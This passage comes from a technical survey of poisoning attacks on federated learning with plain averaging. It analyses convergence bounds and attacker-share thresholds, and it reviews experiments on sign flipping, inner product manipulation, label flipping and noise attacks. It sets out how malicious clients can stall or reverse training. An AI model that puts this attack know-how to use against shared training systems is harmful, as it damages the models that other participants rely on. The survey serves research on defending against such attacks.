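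- The loss is smooth. Its gradient changes by at most L times the distance that the model moves.
- The loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, ‖∇F‖² ≥ 2μ(F − F*), where F* is the lowest possible loss. This means that the gradient cannot be small while the loss is still high.
- The noise has zero mean, and its variance is at most s² plus M times the squared length of the expected update.
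- The squared length of the bias is at most m‖∇F‖² + ζ², with m no greater than 1. The first part fades as training approaches the minimum and the second does not.

Let D_T be the expected loss after T rounds minus F*. If m is below 1 and the constant learning rate η is at most 1/((M + 1)L), then

D_T ≤ (1 − ημ(1 − m))^T D_0 + ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)) + ηLs²/(2μ(1 − m))

The first term shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each round. The other two do not depend on T, and together they form the error floor. A smaller learning rate lowers the noise term but not the bias term. Ajalloeian and Stich construct a case in which the length of the gradient cannot fall below the level given by their analysis, so a better proof could not remove the floor in general.

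This bound also covers the attacks described above, although the paper does not discuss them. Under IPM with IID data, the expected average is c times the true gradient, so the bias is (c − 1) times the gradient, which gives m = (1 − c)² and ζ = 0. The condition m < 1 holds exactly when c is positive, so the theorem has the same threshold as the simple derivation. Since ζ = 0, there is no bias floor, and training is only slower. For attackers who send a constant vector a, applying the theorem to (1 − β)F, the honest clients' contribution to the loss, gives a constant bias of βa and a floor on F of β²‖a‖²/(2μ(1 − β)²). With μ = 1, this floor equals the remaining loss in the table for the constant push.

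Neural networks need not satisfy the PL condition. With smoothness alone, Ajalloeian and Stich can bound only the average squared length of the gradient, with a floor of ζ²/(1 − m) plus a noise term. A bounded gradient does not guarantee a bounded loss. In their example, the loss is curved near its minimum and linear everywhere else, with a slope of steepness 1. Adding a constant bias of −2 to the gradient makes a model that starts on the positive slope move away from the minimum forever. One attacker among ten could cause the same failure by always sending −10, because the honest clients contribute at most 0.9 to the average and the attacker contributes −1.

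Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, derived a floor on the average squared length of the gradient under plain averaging. They assume that every poisoned client's gradient stays within a distance A of the true gradient, whatever the current model. Since the server gives the poisoned clients a combined weight of β, they can shift its average by at most βA. The floor is proportional to β²A², so, as with the constant push, it grows with the square of both the attackers' share and the size of their deviation. Peng and colleagues prove that the assumption holds for a simple classifier (softmax regression) when attackers can change only the labels of their data, and A also stayed bounded in their experiments on neural networks. The assumption fails for a client that can send anything.

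Their main theorem covers clients that send momentum, a running average of their past gradients. For clients that send plain gradients, they give a floor proportional to β²σ² + β²A². The noise term, β²σ², is probably pessimistic. Poisoned clients still draw random mini-batches, so their noise has zero mean, and a smaller learning rate would reduce the noise's effect by Ajalloeian and Stich's theorem or its version without the PL condition.

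With robust aggregation rules such as the median, gradient noise does cause an error that remains however long training runs. Differences between honest clients' data cause another. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved upper and lower bounds of the same order for a broad class of such rules. Sending momentum instead of fresh gradients removes the error from noise, but the error from data differences is unavoidable.

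### A method designed for too few attackers

Many robust rules require the operator to guess the number of attackers they should withstand, f̂. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, proved that guessing too low can make the loss grow without limit. For any f̂ below the true number f, with f less than half of n, there is a rule designed for f̂ attackers, a set of loss functions and an attack that produce this result from any starting point and with any constant learning rate.

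The proof uses the trimmed mean, which drops the f̂ largest and f̂ smallest values in each coordinate. Every client has the loss w²/2. In round t, each attacker reports a model equal to n times the absolute value of the honest clients' result, plus t. The server trims f̂ of these false values, but f − f̂ remain in the average. The next value of w is at least t(f − f̂)/(n − 2f̂), which grows without bound as t increases.

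Plain averaging is the trimmed mean with f̂ = 0, which discards nothing, so the last formula becomes tf/n. A single attacker among ten clients therefore pushes w above t/10 in round t + 1. Plain averaging also meets the paper's formal definition of a rule designed for zero attackers. The definition requires the output to be close to the mean of any n − f̂ clients, and when f̂ = 0 the only such group is all of them. The theorem on training explicitly allows f̂ = 0, but a companion theorem on a single aggregation step requires f̂ > 0 and so does not cover plain averaging.

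For plain averaging, this result adds little to the older proof that one client can set the average to any value, since the attack again relies on updates that grow without limit. It also shows only that training can fail, not that every attack makes it fail. Plain averaging is designed for zero attackers, yet with one IPM attacker among ten at ε = 0.5, c is 0.85 and training converges. The result matters more for people who use robust rules, who might expect that slightly underestimating the number of attackers would do only slight harm.

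In the paper's experiment, underestimating the number of attackers by one sharply reduced accuracy. Four of 16 clients sent random vectors while the others, whose data were fairly similar, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 by FedAvg. A trimmed mean set for four attackers reached 75.8% accuracy. Setting it for three reduced accuracy to 25.7%, and setting it for zero, which is plain averaging, reduced it to 10.0%, the level of chance. Overestimating the number of attackers also raises the worst-case error. Chen and colleagues prove that when the guess f̂ is at least the true number f, the worst-case error floor is proportional to f̂/(n − f − f̂) times a measure of how much the honest clients' gradients differ. With four attackers among 16 clients, raising f̂ from four to seven nearly triples this floor.

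## What do experiments show as the number of attackers rises?

In every published sweep, plain averaging does worse as the number of attackers rises, though how quickly varies a lot. Few papers vary the number of attackers with undefended averaging. Most include plain averaging only as a weak baseline for a new defence, and report less about it than about the defence.

### One to four attackers in a forecasting task

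Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues (2022) report the most direct test of FedSGD in *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting*. They trained a model to predict households' near-term electricity use, using half-hourly consumption data for 300 customers of Ausgrid, an Australian electricity distributor, from July 2012 to June 2013. They shuffled the training data, which came from 210 customers, and gave ten clients equal amounts, so the clients' data are roughly IID and each client has a tenth of the weight. Each client sent one mini-batch gradient per round, which makes this FedSGD in the strict sense.

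The model combines an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a sequence step by step, with a convolutional network, which detects local patterns. Without attackers, its forecasts differed from actual consumption by an average of 9.7%, a measure called mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). Four other networks had errors between 10.9% and 16.4%.

Husnoo and colleagues then introduced three kinds of attack. Data poisoners perturb some of their inputs but leave the target values unchanged. Model poisoners try to maximise the combined model's test error. In collusion, a group of clients uses both methods. The table gives FedSGD's MAPE in per cent, averaged over five runs.

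| Compromised clients out of 10 | Data poisoning | Model poisoning | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 20.1 | – |
| 2 | 25.7 | 27.1 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 38.9 | 42.2 | 34.0 |
| 4 | – | – | 39.5 |

One compromised client roughly doubles the error, and three roughly quadruple it. Model poisoning is only slightly worse than data poisoning for the same number of compromised clients. This is surprising because a model poisoner can do unlimited damage to a plain average.

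The study also plots training loss by round. Without attackers, FedSGD converged after 47 rounds. Husnoo and colleagues write that its convergence "deteriorates rapidly" with more attackers, and they describe the curves as diverging. That could mean that the loss kept rising, or only that the curves moved apart from one another. The final errors don't show which. The highest mean squared error (MSE) under attack was 0.82, about five times the value without attackers, so if the loss did keep rising, it had not risen far when training stopped.

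### Problems with the forecasting figures

The main gap in the study by Husnoo and colleagues is that it does not report how strong the attacks were. They do not say how large a disturbance the poisoned inputs contain. For model poisoning, they list several possible techniques, including backdoors, without saying which one they used. They define the aim of data poisoning as causing as many misclassifications as possible, although a forecast of electricity use has no classes. The 20.1% error with one model poisoner depends on the strength of that client's attack, and a different update could have produced almost any other error.

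The collusion results are also hard to explain. Two colluding clients raised the error to 19.3%, compared with 25.7% for two clients that poisoned their data separately and 27.1% for two separate model poisoners. Colluders can always do what they would have done alone, so the best coordinated attack must be at least as harmful as the best uncoordinated one. The server only adds up the updates, so the false vectors affect the result only through their sum. The colluders' vectors may have been shorter or may have partly cancelled each other. The difference could also be due to chance, because the paper gives only averages of five runs, not how much the runs varied.

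Some of the paper's reported errors are inconsistent. It reports both the mean squared error (MSE) and its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE). For three data poisoners the MSE is 0.7319, whose square root is 0.856, but the reported RMSE is 1.2398. Averaging over five runs cannot explain this, because the average of several square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. The reported RMSE exceeds the square root of the MSE in six of the nine attacked FedSGD settings. Perhaps the two measures come from data on different scales, or from different runs.

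A table on privacy noise also looks wrong. In differential privacy, a smaller privacy budget means more noise, yet FedSGD's error is 9.7% at a budget of 0.01 and 26.4% at 0.1. The two rows may be swapped.

All three error measures rise with each added attacker, under each attack, so the direction of the effect is probably right, but its size is much less certain. A classifier with ten equally common classes is useless at 10% accuracy, but the study gives no equivalent threshold for a load forecast, because it doesn't include a simple forecast for comparison, such as repeating the previous day's consumption.

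### Does the error grow as the formulas predict?

According to the formulas for limited attacks, zero-mean noise raises the loss roughly in proportion to the number of attackers, while a constant push of fixed size raises it in proportion to the square of β/(1 − β). These predictions can be compared with the forecasting results.

A third pattern appears when attackers follow the training procedure but use false data. Suppose the honest clients have the loss w²/2, and the poisoned clients, whose data fit best at w = u, have the loss (w − u)²/2. If a share β of the clients is poisoned, the average gradient is w − βu, so training ends at w = βu. The honest clients' loss there is β²u²/2, which grows with the square of the attacker share.

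The table shows the extra error from one, two and three attackers as a multiple of the extra error from one. In the measured rows, extra error is the MSE from Husnoo and colleagues minus their MSE without attackers.

| | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, measured | 1 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Model poisoning, measured | 1 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| Zero-mean noise, calculated | 1 | 2 | 3 |
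| Training on false data, calculated | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Constant push, calculated | 1 | 5.1 | 14.9 |

The measured errors grow more slowly than either formula for a biased attack predicts, and the noise formula comes closest. The attack may still have been biased, because a small bias can also produce growth that looks linear. If the model already errs by e in some direction, a further bias b in the same direction adds 2eb + b² to the squared error, and 2eb dominates when b is small.

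Slow training could also account for part of the error. If the attackers had sent updates of ordinary size in the opposite direction (ε = 1), the progress factor c would have been 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for one, two and three attackers. Matching the 47 rounds of the attack-free run would then take about 47/c rounds, or 59, 78 and 118. A run that stopped sooner would show a raised error while the model was still improving. Continuing the attacked runs for several hundred rounds would show how much of the error comes from slow training and how much from bias.

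### Ten workers on a shared radio channel

An earlier paper, *BEV-SGD* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2021), tests the threshold at which training reverses. It studies federated learning "over the air", in which all clients transmit their gradients at the same time on the same radio frequencies. The radio waves add up on the way, so the server receives the sum of the gradients in a single transmission. Because it never receives individual updates, it cannot take a median or discard an outlier.

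Without power adjustment, a client near the antenna would drown out one far away. The usual remedy is channel inversion, in which each client adjusts its power so that all signals arrive equally strong. A client with a bad connection cannot exceed its maximum power, so the others lower theirs to match its signal. The server then receives the sum of the honest gradients multiplied by a constant, which adjusting the learning rate can offset. Apart from radio noise, this is plain averaging. In a test without attackers, Fan and colleagues found that channel inversion performed almost the same as an error-free average.

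The attackers in this experiment computed their gradients honestly, reversed the sign and transmitted at full power, since they had no reason to reduce it. If all n clients have the same maximum power and similar channels, the paper's formulas imply that an attacker's signal is on average √(πn)/2 times as strong as an honest client's. For ten clients this factor is 2.8, so the attack is sign flipping with ε = 2.8.

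Fan and colleagues propose best effort voting, in which honest clients also transmit at full power. An attacker is then no stronger on average than an honest client, so ε = 1. The server still only adds up what it receives, but each client's weight now varies randomly with its channel quality. The two schemes therefore have different attack strengths on the same task. The table gives c for each, calculated from 1 − β(1 + ε).

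| Attackers out of 10 | c with channel inversion (ε = 2.8) | c with full power (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.14 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.52 | 0.2 |

The task was to recognise handwritten digits with a small network of about 51,000 parameters. With fewer than four attackers, channel inversion and full power both converged, but more slowly as attackers were added. With four, channel inversion failed, while full power still converged. At that count, c is clearly negative for channel inversion and positive for full power.

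The agreement is weaker at three attackers. Fan and colleagues give the limit for channel inversion as n/(1 + √(πn)) attackers, which is 1.5 for ten clients, and call their results consistent with it. Their convergence condition leads to n/(1 + √(πn)/2), or 2.6, so the printed limit seems to be missing a factor of one half. With either limit, three attackers should have stopped training from converging, but Fan and colleagues report that it converged with up to three. The formula uses average channel strengths, and the researchers chose the attackers at random, so attackers with poor channels could explain the difference.

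Two further tests, each with a single attacker, show that the number of attackers alone can be a poor predictor of whether training converges. When the attacker had the weakest of the ten channels, it had about 0.9 times the weight of an honest client, by a calculation from the same channel model. Training converged as long as the learning rate was not too high. When the attacker had the strongest channel, it had the weight of about 5.3 honest clients. That should leave c at about 0.37, enough for slow progress, but training with channel inversion failed. With a lower learning rate, the model moved in the right direction for only a few iterations.

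So one attacker with a strong channel had an effect that three randomly chosen attackers did not, even though three average attackers together count for about 8.4 honest clients. Fan and colleagues do not explain this. The learning rate may have differed between the experiments, and a large step can make training unstable even when the average update points in the right direction.

### Larger federations

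More recent papers usually test FedAvg with several local steps instead of strict FedSGD, and often give each client a different mix of data. Their results are relevant to plain averaging in general, but the formula for c is only a rough guide in these settings.

Xiao and colleagues tested FedAvg as a baseline with 30% and 60% attackers. In each round, the server drew ten of the 40 clients at random, and each took five local steps. The main tasks under attack were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. They report that with 30% attackers, none of the baselines, including FedAvg, stayed stable across all the attacks. With 60%, they report that their own method, BR-DRAG, kept converging and outperformed the rest. BR-DRAG corrects each update using a direction the server computes from a small trusted dataset.

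For sign flipping, the two attacker shares, 30% and 60%, lie on either side of the 50% threshold, with c = 0.4 and c = −0.2. In the study's noise attack, each attacker multiplies its own update by a random number with mean zero, so on average it contributes nothing. The expected value of c is then 1 − β, which is 0.7 at 30% and 0.4 at 60%. Even a majority of such attackers would slow plain averaging and make it erratic without reversing it on average. Because the study tested only two shares, it cannot show where between them the decline becomes steep.

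Drawing clients at random also makes the threshold less sharp. With 12 attackers among the 40 clients, a round of ten clients includes three attackers on average. But about 9% of rounds include exactly five, which is enough for sign flipping to cancel the honest updates if the data are IID, and nearly 3% include six or more, which moves the model backwards. With 24 attackers, about 65% of rounds move the model backwards and 13% still move it forwards, so curves from such runs can be jagged on both sides of the threshold.

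*XFED* (2026) presents an attack in which malicious clients do not coordinate, and tests it at lower attacker shares, from 1% to 30%. It uses FedAvg on handwritten digits and on Purchase, a set of shopping records. The damage rose with the attacker share. The attack was very effective against FedAvg, as were the existing attacks in the comparison, so a lack of coordination among attackers is little protection. In one setting, the server selected 100 of 10,000 clients per round. If 1% of all clients are malicious, a round then includes one attacker on average, and more than a third of rounds include none.

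Two other studies tested averaging with some protection against increasing numbers of attackers. *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 500 clients, sampled a tenth of them per round, and set the malicious share at 5%, 10% and 15%. One of its comparison methods, CRFL, keeps the average but limits the size of the resulting model. The table shows CRFL's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Attack | 5% malicious | 10% malicious | 15% malicious |
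|---|---|---|---|
| LIE ("a little is enough") | 71.6 | 67.5 | 62.7 |
| Fang | 67.6 | 38.4 | 28.2 |
| Min-Max | 68.1 | 46.7 | 32.7 |

The LIE attack hides small deviations within the normal spread of honest updates, and accuracy falls by four or five points with each increase in the share of malicious clients. The Fang attack pushes the model against the direction in which it would otherwise move. It lowers accuracy by 29 points when the share of malicious clients rises from 5% to 10%, and by another 10 points at the next increase. Accuracy under the same aggregation method can therefore fall gradually or abruptly, depending on the attack. In Min-Max, the attackers send updates as far as possible from the honest average, but no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Wu and colleagues record the highest accuracy that each run reached, so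 their figures would not show any later collapse.

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, tested higher shares of attackers, from 10% to 40% of 200 clients. They found that centred clipping, which averages the updates after shortening any that lie far from a reference point, diverged on CIFAR-10 when 40% of clients sent inverted gradients and the data was very uneven across clients. Plain averaging lacks that protection, but it might not diverge under the same conditions, because clipping can itself introduce a bias.

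### The attacker-count sweeps side by side

Only the two older studies use strict FedSGD, and only Husnoo and colleagues give an error figure for each number of attackers. The last row is for an average with a limit on the model's size, which is similar to plain averaging but not the same method.

| Study and rule | Clients (n) | Attackers (f) | Task | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, FedSGD by channel inversion | 10 | up to 4 | Digits | Sign flipping at full power | Slower below 4, fails at 4 |
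| Fan and colleagues, FedSGD at full power | 10 | up to 4 | Digits | Sign flipping at full power | Slower, still converges at 4 |
| Husnoo and colleagues, FedSGD | 10 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Electricity use | Data poisoning | MAPE 9.7, 18.2, 25.7, 38.9 |
| Husnoo and colleagues, FedSGD | 10 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Electricity use | Model poisoning | MAPE 9.7, 20.1, 27.1, 42.2 |
| Husnoo and colleagues, FedSGD | 10 | 2, 3, 4 | Electricity use | Collusion | MAPE 19.3, 34.0, 39.5 |
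| Xiao and colleagues, FedAvg | 40, with 10 per round | 12, 24 | Photographs | Noise, sign flipping, label flipping | Not stable across attacks at 12, worse than BR-DRAG at 24 |
| *XFED*, FedAvg | 10,000 in one setting | 1% to 30% | Digits, shopping records | Several kinds of model poisoning | Damage grows with the share |
| Wu and colleagues, average with limited model size | 500, with 50 per round | 25, 50, 75 | Photographs | Fang | Accuracy 67.6, 38.4, 28.2 |

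### Gradual decline and sudden failure

The forecasting errors rise fairly steadily as attackers are added, while training in the radio experiment is slow with three attackers and fails with four. The same formula can produce both patterns because the effect of a lower c compounds from round to round.

The table shows this for the loss w²/2 with a learning rate of 0.1 and no noise. It gives the distance from the minimum after 100 rounds, from a starting distance of 1, at the two attack strengths from the radio experiment.

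| Attackers out of 10 | Distance left at ε = 1 | Distance left at ε = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 159 |

At ε = 1, each added attacker makes the remaining distance to the best model about eight or nine times as large. But the first few increases would barely change a classifier's accuracy, since a model 0.002 from the best one classifies almost every image the same way. Accuracy would stay near its maximum, then drop once the distance was large enough to change how many images are classified correctly. At ε = 2.8, the drop comes with fewer attackers and is steeper.

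Accuracy also cannot fall much below chance, so it flattens again after a collapse. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, plain averaging had already reached chance level with four attackers, so adding more could hardly have lowered its accuracy further. Forecasting error has no upper limit, so the choice of measure may partly explain why performance declined steadily in the electricity study but collapsed abruptly in image classification.

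Training length has a similar effect. If c is positive and the attack leaves no permanent bias, a long enough run reaches the usual accuracy, so accuracy does not decline as attackers are added until c reaches zero. In short runs, accuracy declines gradually because each added attacker leaves the model farther from convergence when training stops.

Some sweeps also change the strength of the attack along with the number of attackers, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, point out that plain averaging copes with inner product manipulation at ε = 0.1. The formula agrees, since even nine attackers among 20 clients leave c at about 0.5, or half the normal speed. For their own tests of robust rules, Wang and colleagues therefore chose a much stronger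 version, with ε = 3(n − f)/f. That is exactly three times the strength that stops plain averaging, whatever the number of attackers. (As printed, the formula has a sign that would make the attack speed training up, presumably by mistake.)

With this attack strength, c = −2(1 − β). One attacker among 20 clients would drive a plain average backwards at 1.9 times its normal speed, and nine would do so at 1.1 times. The reversal slows because the attackers' combined push is always three times the honest clients' total, which shrinks as attackers replace honest clients. A sweep of plain averaging under this attack would show failure at every attacker count, with the fastest reversal when there was only one attacker.

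## How much do attack strength, data differences and local training matter?

With a quarter of the clients malicious, plain averaging can lose about one percentage point of accuracy or do no better than random guessing. The outcome depends on what the attackers send, how much the clients' data differ, and how long each client trains before it replies. Li and colleagues varied all three while keeping the number of attackers fixed, and reported plain averaging's accuracy in every setting.

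### Twenty clients, five of them Byzantine

They simulated 20 clients, five of them Byzantine, on two image classification tasks. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they trained a small two-layer network with batches of 128 images per client. For CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, they trained a compact convolutional transformer, a more complex classifier, with batches of 64.

FedSGD ran for 6,000 rounds, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 2,000 rounds, 0.05 until round 5,000 and 0.025 after that. FedAvg ran for 600 rounds with 50 local steps per round. It used the same three learning rates, changing them at rounds 200 and 500. Each client therefore took 30,000 steps under FedAvg, compared with 6,000 under FedSGD.

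For the IID runs, Li and colleagues divided the training images at random into 20 parts. For the non-IID runs, they divided each class separately, drawing the clients' shares from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1. This gives a few clients most of a class's images and leaves many with almost none.

The table shows the accuracy (%) of plain averaging under FedSGD with IID data. The factor c is the predicted training speed relative to a run without attackers. LIE is the "a little is enough" attack.

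| Attack by 5 of 20 clients | Predicted c | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 97.13 | 82.35 |
| IPM, ε = 0.5 | 0.625 | 96.16 | 81.22 |
| IPM, ε = 100 | −24.25 | 10.32 | 10.00 |
| Sign flipping | 0.5 | 95.19 | 57.62 |
| Label flipping | – | 96.70 | 75.86 |
| LIE | – | 96.98 | 10.00 |
| Noise | – | 11.35 | 10.00 |

With five attackers among 20 clients, IPM stops training at ε = 3. Li and colleagues tested one strength well below this threshold and one far above it, and the results agree with the sign of c. At ε = 0.5, 6,000 rounds make about as much progress as 3,750 rounds without attackers, and the results were only about one point lower on each task. At ε = 100, every step goes the wrong way and is 24 times as long as usual.

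The final models that scored near 10% probably gave the same answer for every image. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, of which 1,135 are ones and 1,032 are twos, so a model that always answers "1" scores 11.35% and one that always answers "2" scores 10.32%. These are exactly the scores under noise and strong IPM. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each class, so any constant answer scores 10.00%.

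Because the noise has a mean of 0.1, it shifts every entry of the server's average by 0.025. At a learning rate of 0.1, this moves each parameter by 0.0025 per round in the same direction, which adds up to 5 over the first 2,000 rounds if the honest gradients do not counteract it. The random part of the noise moves each parameter by about 0.0035 per round, but its direction changes, so the total over the same period is only about 0.16. The collapse is therefore mainly evidence of the effect of the noise's nonzero mean, and zero-mean noise of the same variance might have done much less harm.

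### Why does sign flipping cost more than weak IPM?

The factor c does not explain the result for sign flipping on CIFAR-10. Based on c, training should run at 50% of its normal speed under sign flipping and 62.5% under weak IPM, but accuracy fell by almost 25 points under sign flipping and about one point under weak IPM.

The signal-to-noise ratio helps explain the difference. With 25% attackers, sign flipping cuts the ratio to a quarter, as if every client had used batches of 16 images instead of 64. Weak IPM cuts it only to three-quarters, equivalent to batches of 48. This explanation also fits the MNIST result, where sign flipping caused a drop of only two points, since Li and colleagues note that gradients on MNIST usually vary less.

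None of the studies discussed here tests this explanation directly. A simple test would be to train without attackers, using half the learning rate and batches of 16. If noise is the cause, accuracy should fall to about 58%. Li and colleagues varied the batch size, but only under the LIE attack.

Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) provide some indirect evidence in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, with ten clients, four of them malicious, and batches of ten images. They mainly studied SafeguardSGD, a filter that excludes clients whose gradients, summed over many rounds, drift away from the others'. In some tests the filter excluded nobody, so the server in effect took a plain average. They also ran plain averaging without the filter under sign flipping.

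| What the four attackers sent | c | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the server used only the six honest clients) | 1 | 91.7 | 68.0 |
| Gradients multiplied by −0.6 | 0.36 | 89.3 | 60.0 |
| Gradients multiplied by −1 (sign flipping) | 0.2 | 81.4 | 38.3 |

Accuracy fell as the attack became stronger, although c stayed positive. The drop was far larger on the harder task, which had 100 classes. In their main experiments, Allen-Zhu and colleagues tried initial learning rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and reported the best result. Choosing a higher rate can offset much of the slowdown but does not restore the signal-to-noise ratio, so noise is a plausible cause of the remaining drop in accuracy.

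However, the same experiment suggests that noise was not the only problem in the study by Li and colleagues. With 40% sign flippers and ten images per client, the average is as noisy as an honest gradient computed on four images. The equivalent figure for Li and colleagues is 320 images. Yet their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 57.6%, compared with 81.4% in the noisier experiment by Allen-Zhu and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the networks differed and Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained for about 70,000 rounds instead of 6,000, but a gradient based on 320 images is not unusually noisy.

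Memorisation may also have contributed. In the IID runs by Li and colleagues, each client kept its own 2,500 photographs, and the sign flippers were training the model to do badly on theirs. Early in training, all the clients' photographs produce similar gradients. Later, the model fits the honest clients' photographs closely, so their gradients shrink, but it has never learned the attackers' photographs, so those gradients stay large. Sign flipping therefore grows stronger relative to the honest average, even though the data are nominally IID.

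IPM has no such effect, because its false updates shrink along with the honest average. This explanation would also account for the small loss on MNIST, where a model that fits its training images does almost as well on new ones, but it too is untested. Letting all clients draw batches from a shared pool of images would remove the effect and show how much of the damage noise caused.

### Mislabelled data and outdated gradients

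Label flipping lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by 6.5 points on IID CIFAR-10 and by less than half a point on MNIST. When a quarter of the clients flip labels, the model trains on three correct labels for every false one. The prediction that minimises the loss gives the correct class a probability of 75%, so the correct class still ranks first. This holds as long as fewer than half of the labels for a class are false.

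Allen-Zhu and colleagues found that label flipping by four of ten clients did not reduce accuracy. Their filter excluded no clients, and accuracy reached 92.4%, slightly above the 91.7% from honest clients alone. They compare the effect to label smoothing, a standard technique that makes training labels slightly uncertain to prevent overconfidence in the model.

They also had the four clients send gradients that were 1,000 rounds old. Again the filter excluded nobody, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 91%. An outdated gradient usually still points in a useful direction, so a slow client does much less harm than a sign flipper. (A delay of 1,000 rounds was only two passes over the training data.)

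### When clients have different data

Uneven data made some attacks far more damaging. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for plain averaging under FedSGD, in per cent.

| Attack | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.13 | 96.70 | 82.35 | 81.15 |
| IPM, ε = 0.5 | 96.16 | 95.35 | 81.22 | 79.44 |
| Sign flipping | 95.19 | 18.18 | 57.62 | 26.48 |
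| Label flipping | 96.70 | 79.45 | 75.86 | 67.98 |

Without attackers, FedSGD lost about one point or less, so uneven data alone did little harm. Weak IPM did only slightly more harm than before. Its attackers copy the honest average, so their own data doesn't matter. Sign flippers and label flippers compute gradients on their own data, and under the uneven split they may hold most of a class's examples.

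Under the Dirichlet distribution, the five attackers together have about an 18% chance of holding more than half of the images in any one class, so on average they hold the majority in nearly two of the ten classes. Under label flipping, the model should learn the wrong label for those classes and the right one for the others. Accuracy would then fall by about 18% of its attack-free value, to 79% on MNIST and 66% on CIFAR-10. The measured values were 79.45% and 67.98%. This match is closer than we should expect from such a rough estimate, because the number of classes in which the attackers hold the majority depends on the random split.

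Sign flipping has no such limit. If attackers hold most of the images of a class, the average gradient pushes the model to do worse on that class, and the loss on a misclassified image can grow without bound. The classes share most of the network's parameters, so the damage spreads to the other classes. Although attackers are only a quarter of the clients, the probability that they hold most of the images of at least one of the ten classes is about 87%. The usual condition that attackers must be a minority therefore protects the model much less when the data are uneven.

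A larger benchmark, *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), supports the finding on uneven data. It tested 15 attacks against plain averaging and 17 defences, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, which makes the split less uneven than Li and colleagues' split. Under FedSGD, plain averaging's mean accuracy over all the model-poisoning attacks fell from 71.2% with IID data to 47.0% with non-IID data on MNIST, and from 57.4% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10. The smaller fall on CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret because uneven data also lowered accuracy in that benchmark when there were no attackers.

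### Several local steps can strengthen an attack

Under FedAvg, sign flipping reduced the accuracy of plain averaging to 11.35% on MNIST and 10.00% on CIFAR-10, even with IID data. Under FedSGD, accuracy with the same attack was 95.19% and 57.62%. The 50% threshold for sign flipping assumes that false and honest updates are equally long, which was probably not true in these FedAvg runs. This may explain why plain averaging failed with only a quarter of the clients malicious.

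The difference comes from how Li and colleagues carried out the attack. In FedSGD, a sign-flipping client reverses one gradient, but in their FedAvg runs it reversed the gradient at each of its 50 local steps. The attacker's copy of the model therefore moves away from the minimum. The slope often gets steeper farther from the minimum, so the attacker's steps grow longer, while an honest client's steps shrink as it approaches the minimum.

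The table shows how large the effect can be for the one-parameter loss w²/2, assuming 25% attackers and no noise. With a learning rate of 0.1, each honest step multiplies w by 0.9 and each reversed step multiplies it by 1.1.

| Local steps per round | Attack strength ε | Effect of one round on w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | × 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.5 | × 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.4 | × 0.91 |
| 13 | 3.3 | × 1.05 |
| 50 | 117 | × 29 |

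A few local steps speed up training even under attack, because the honest clients make more progress per round. With 13 or more local steps, the attackers' updates are more than three times as long as the honest ones, and the model moves away from the minimum. At 50 steps, a single attacker among 20 clients would multiply w by about 6 per round. A neural network's loss does not keep this simple shape, so these exact figures do not apply to it, but the attack can still grow stronger during local training.

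An attacker could instead train honestly for 50 steps and reverse only the finished update. With IID data, ε would then be about 1, and c would be 0.5 at a 25% share. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe sign flipping as a change to the result of local training. In their IID MNIST experiments, accuracy under sign flipping, averaged over all the aggregation rules, was 51.5% for FedSGD and 81.4% for FedOpt. FedOpt is a variant of FedAvg that lets the server apply its own learning rate to the average change. They set that rate to 1, which makes FedOpt equivalent to FedAvg with equal weights.

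They conclude that model poisoning generally works better against FedSGD than against training with several local steps, and plain averaging shows this pattern in their benchmark. Li and colleagues found the opposite for sign flipping. With IID data, plain averaging's mean accuracy over all the model-poisoning attacks in the benchmark was 71.2% under FedSGD and 75.1% under FedOpt on MNIST, and 57.4% and 63.5% on CIFAR-10. However, local training was not the only difference, because the FedSGD runs had 50 clients and the FedOpt runs 20, with different attacker shares. Some attacks also went against the pattern. For example, the LIE attack on IID MNIST did more damage under FedOpt.

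In Li and colleagues' study, milder attacks also reduced accuracy more under FedAvg. On IID CIFAR-10, weak IPM lowered accuracy from 80.19% to 76.18%, and label flipping lowered it to 69.45%. With non-IID data, FedAvg reached only 63.35% on CIFAR-10 without attackers, so low accuracy under attack in that setting is partly due to local training on uneven data.

### Small deviations and small batches

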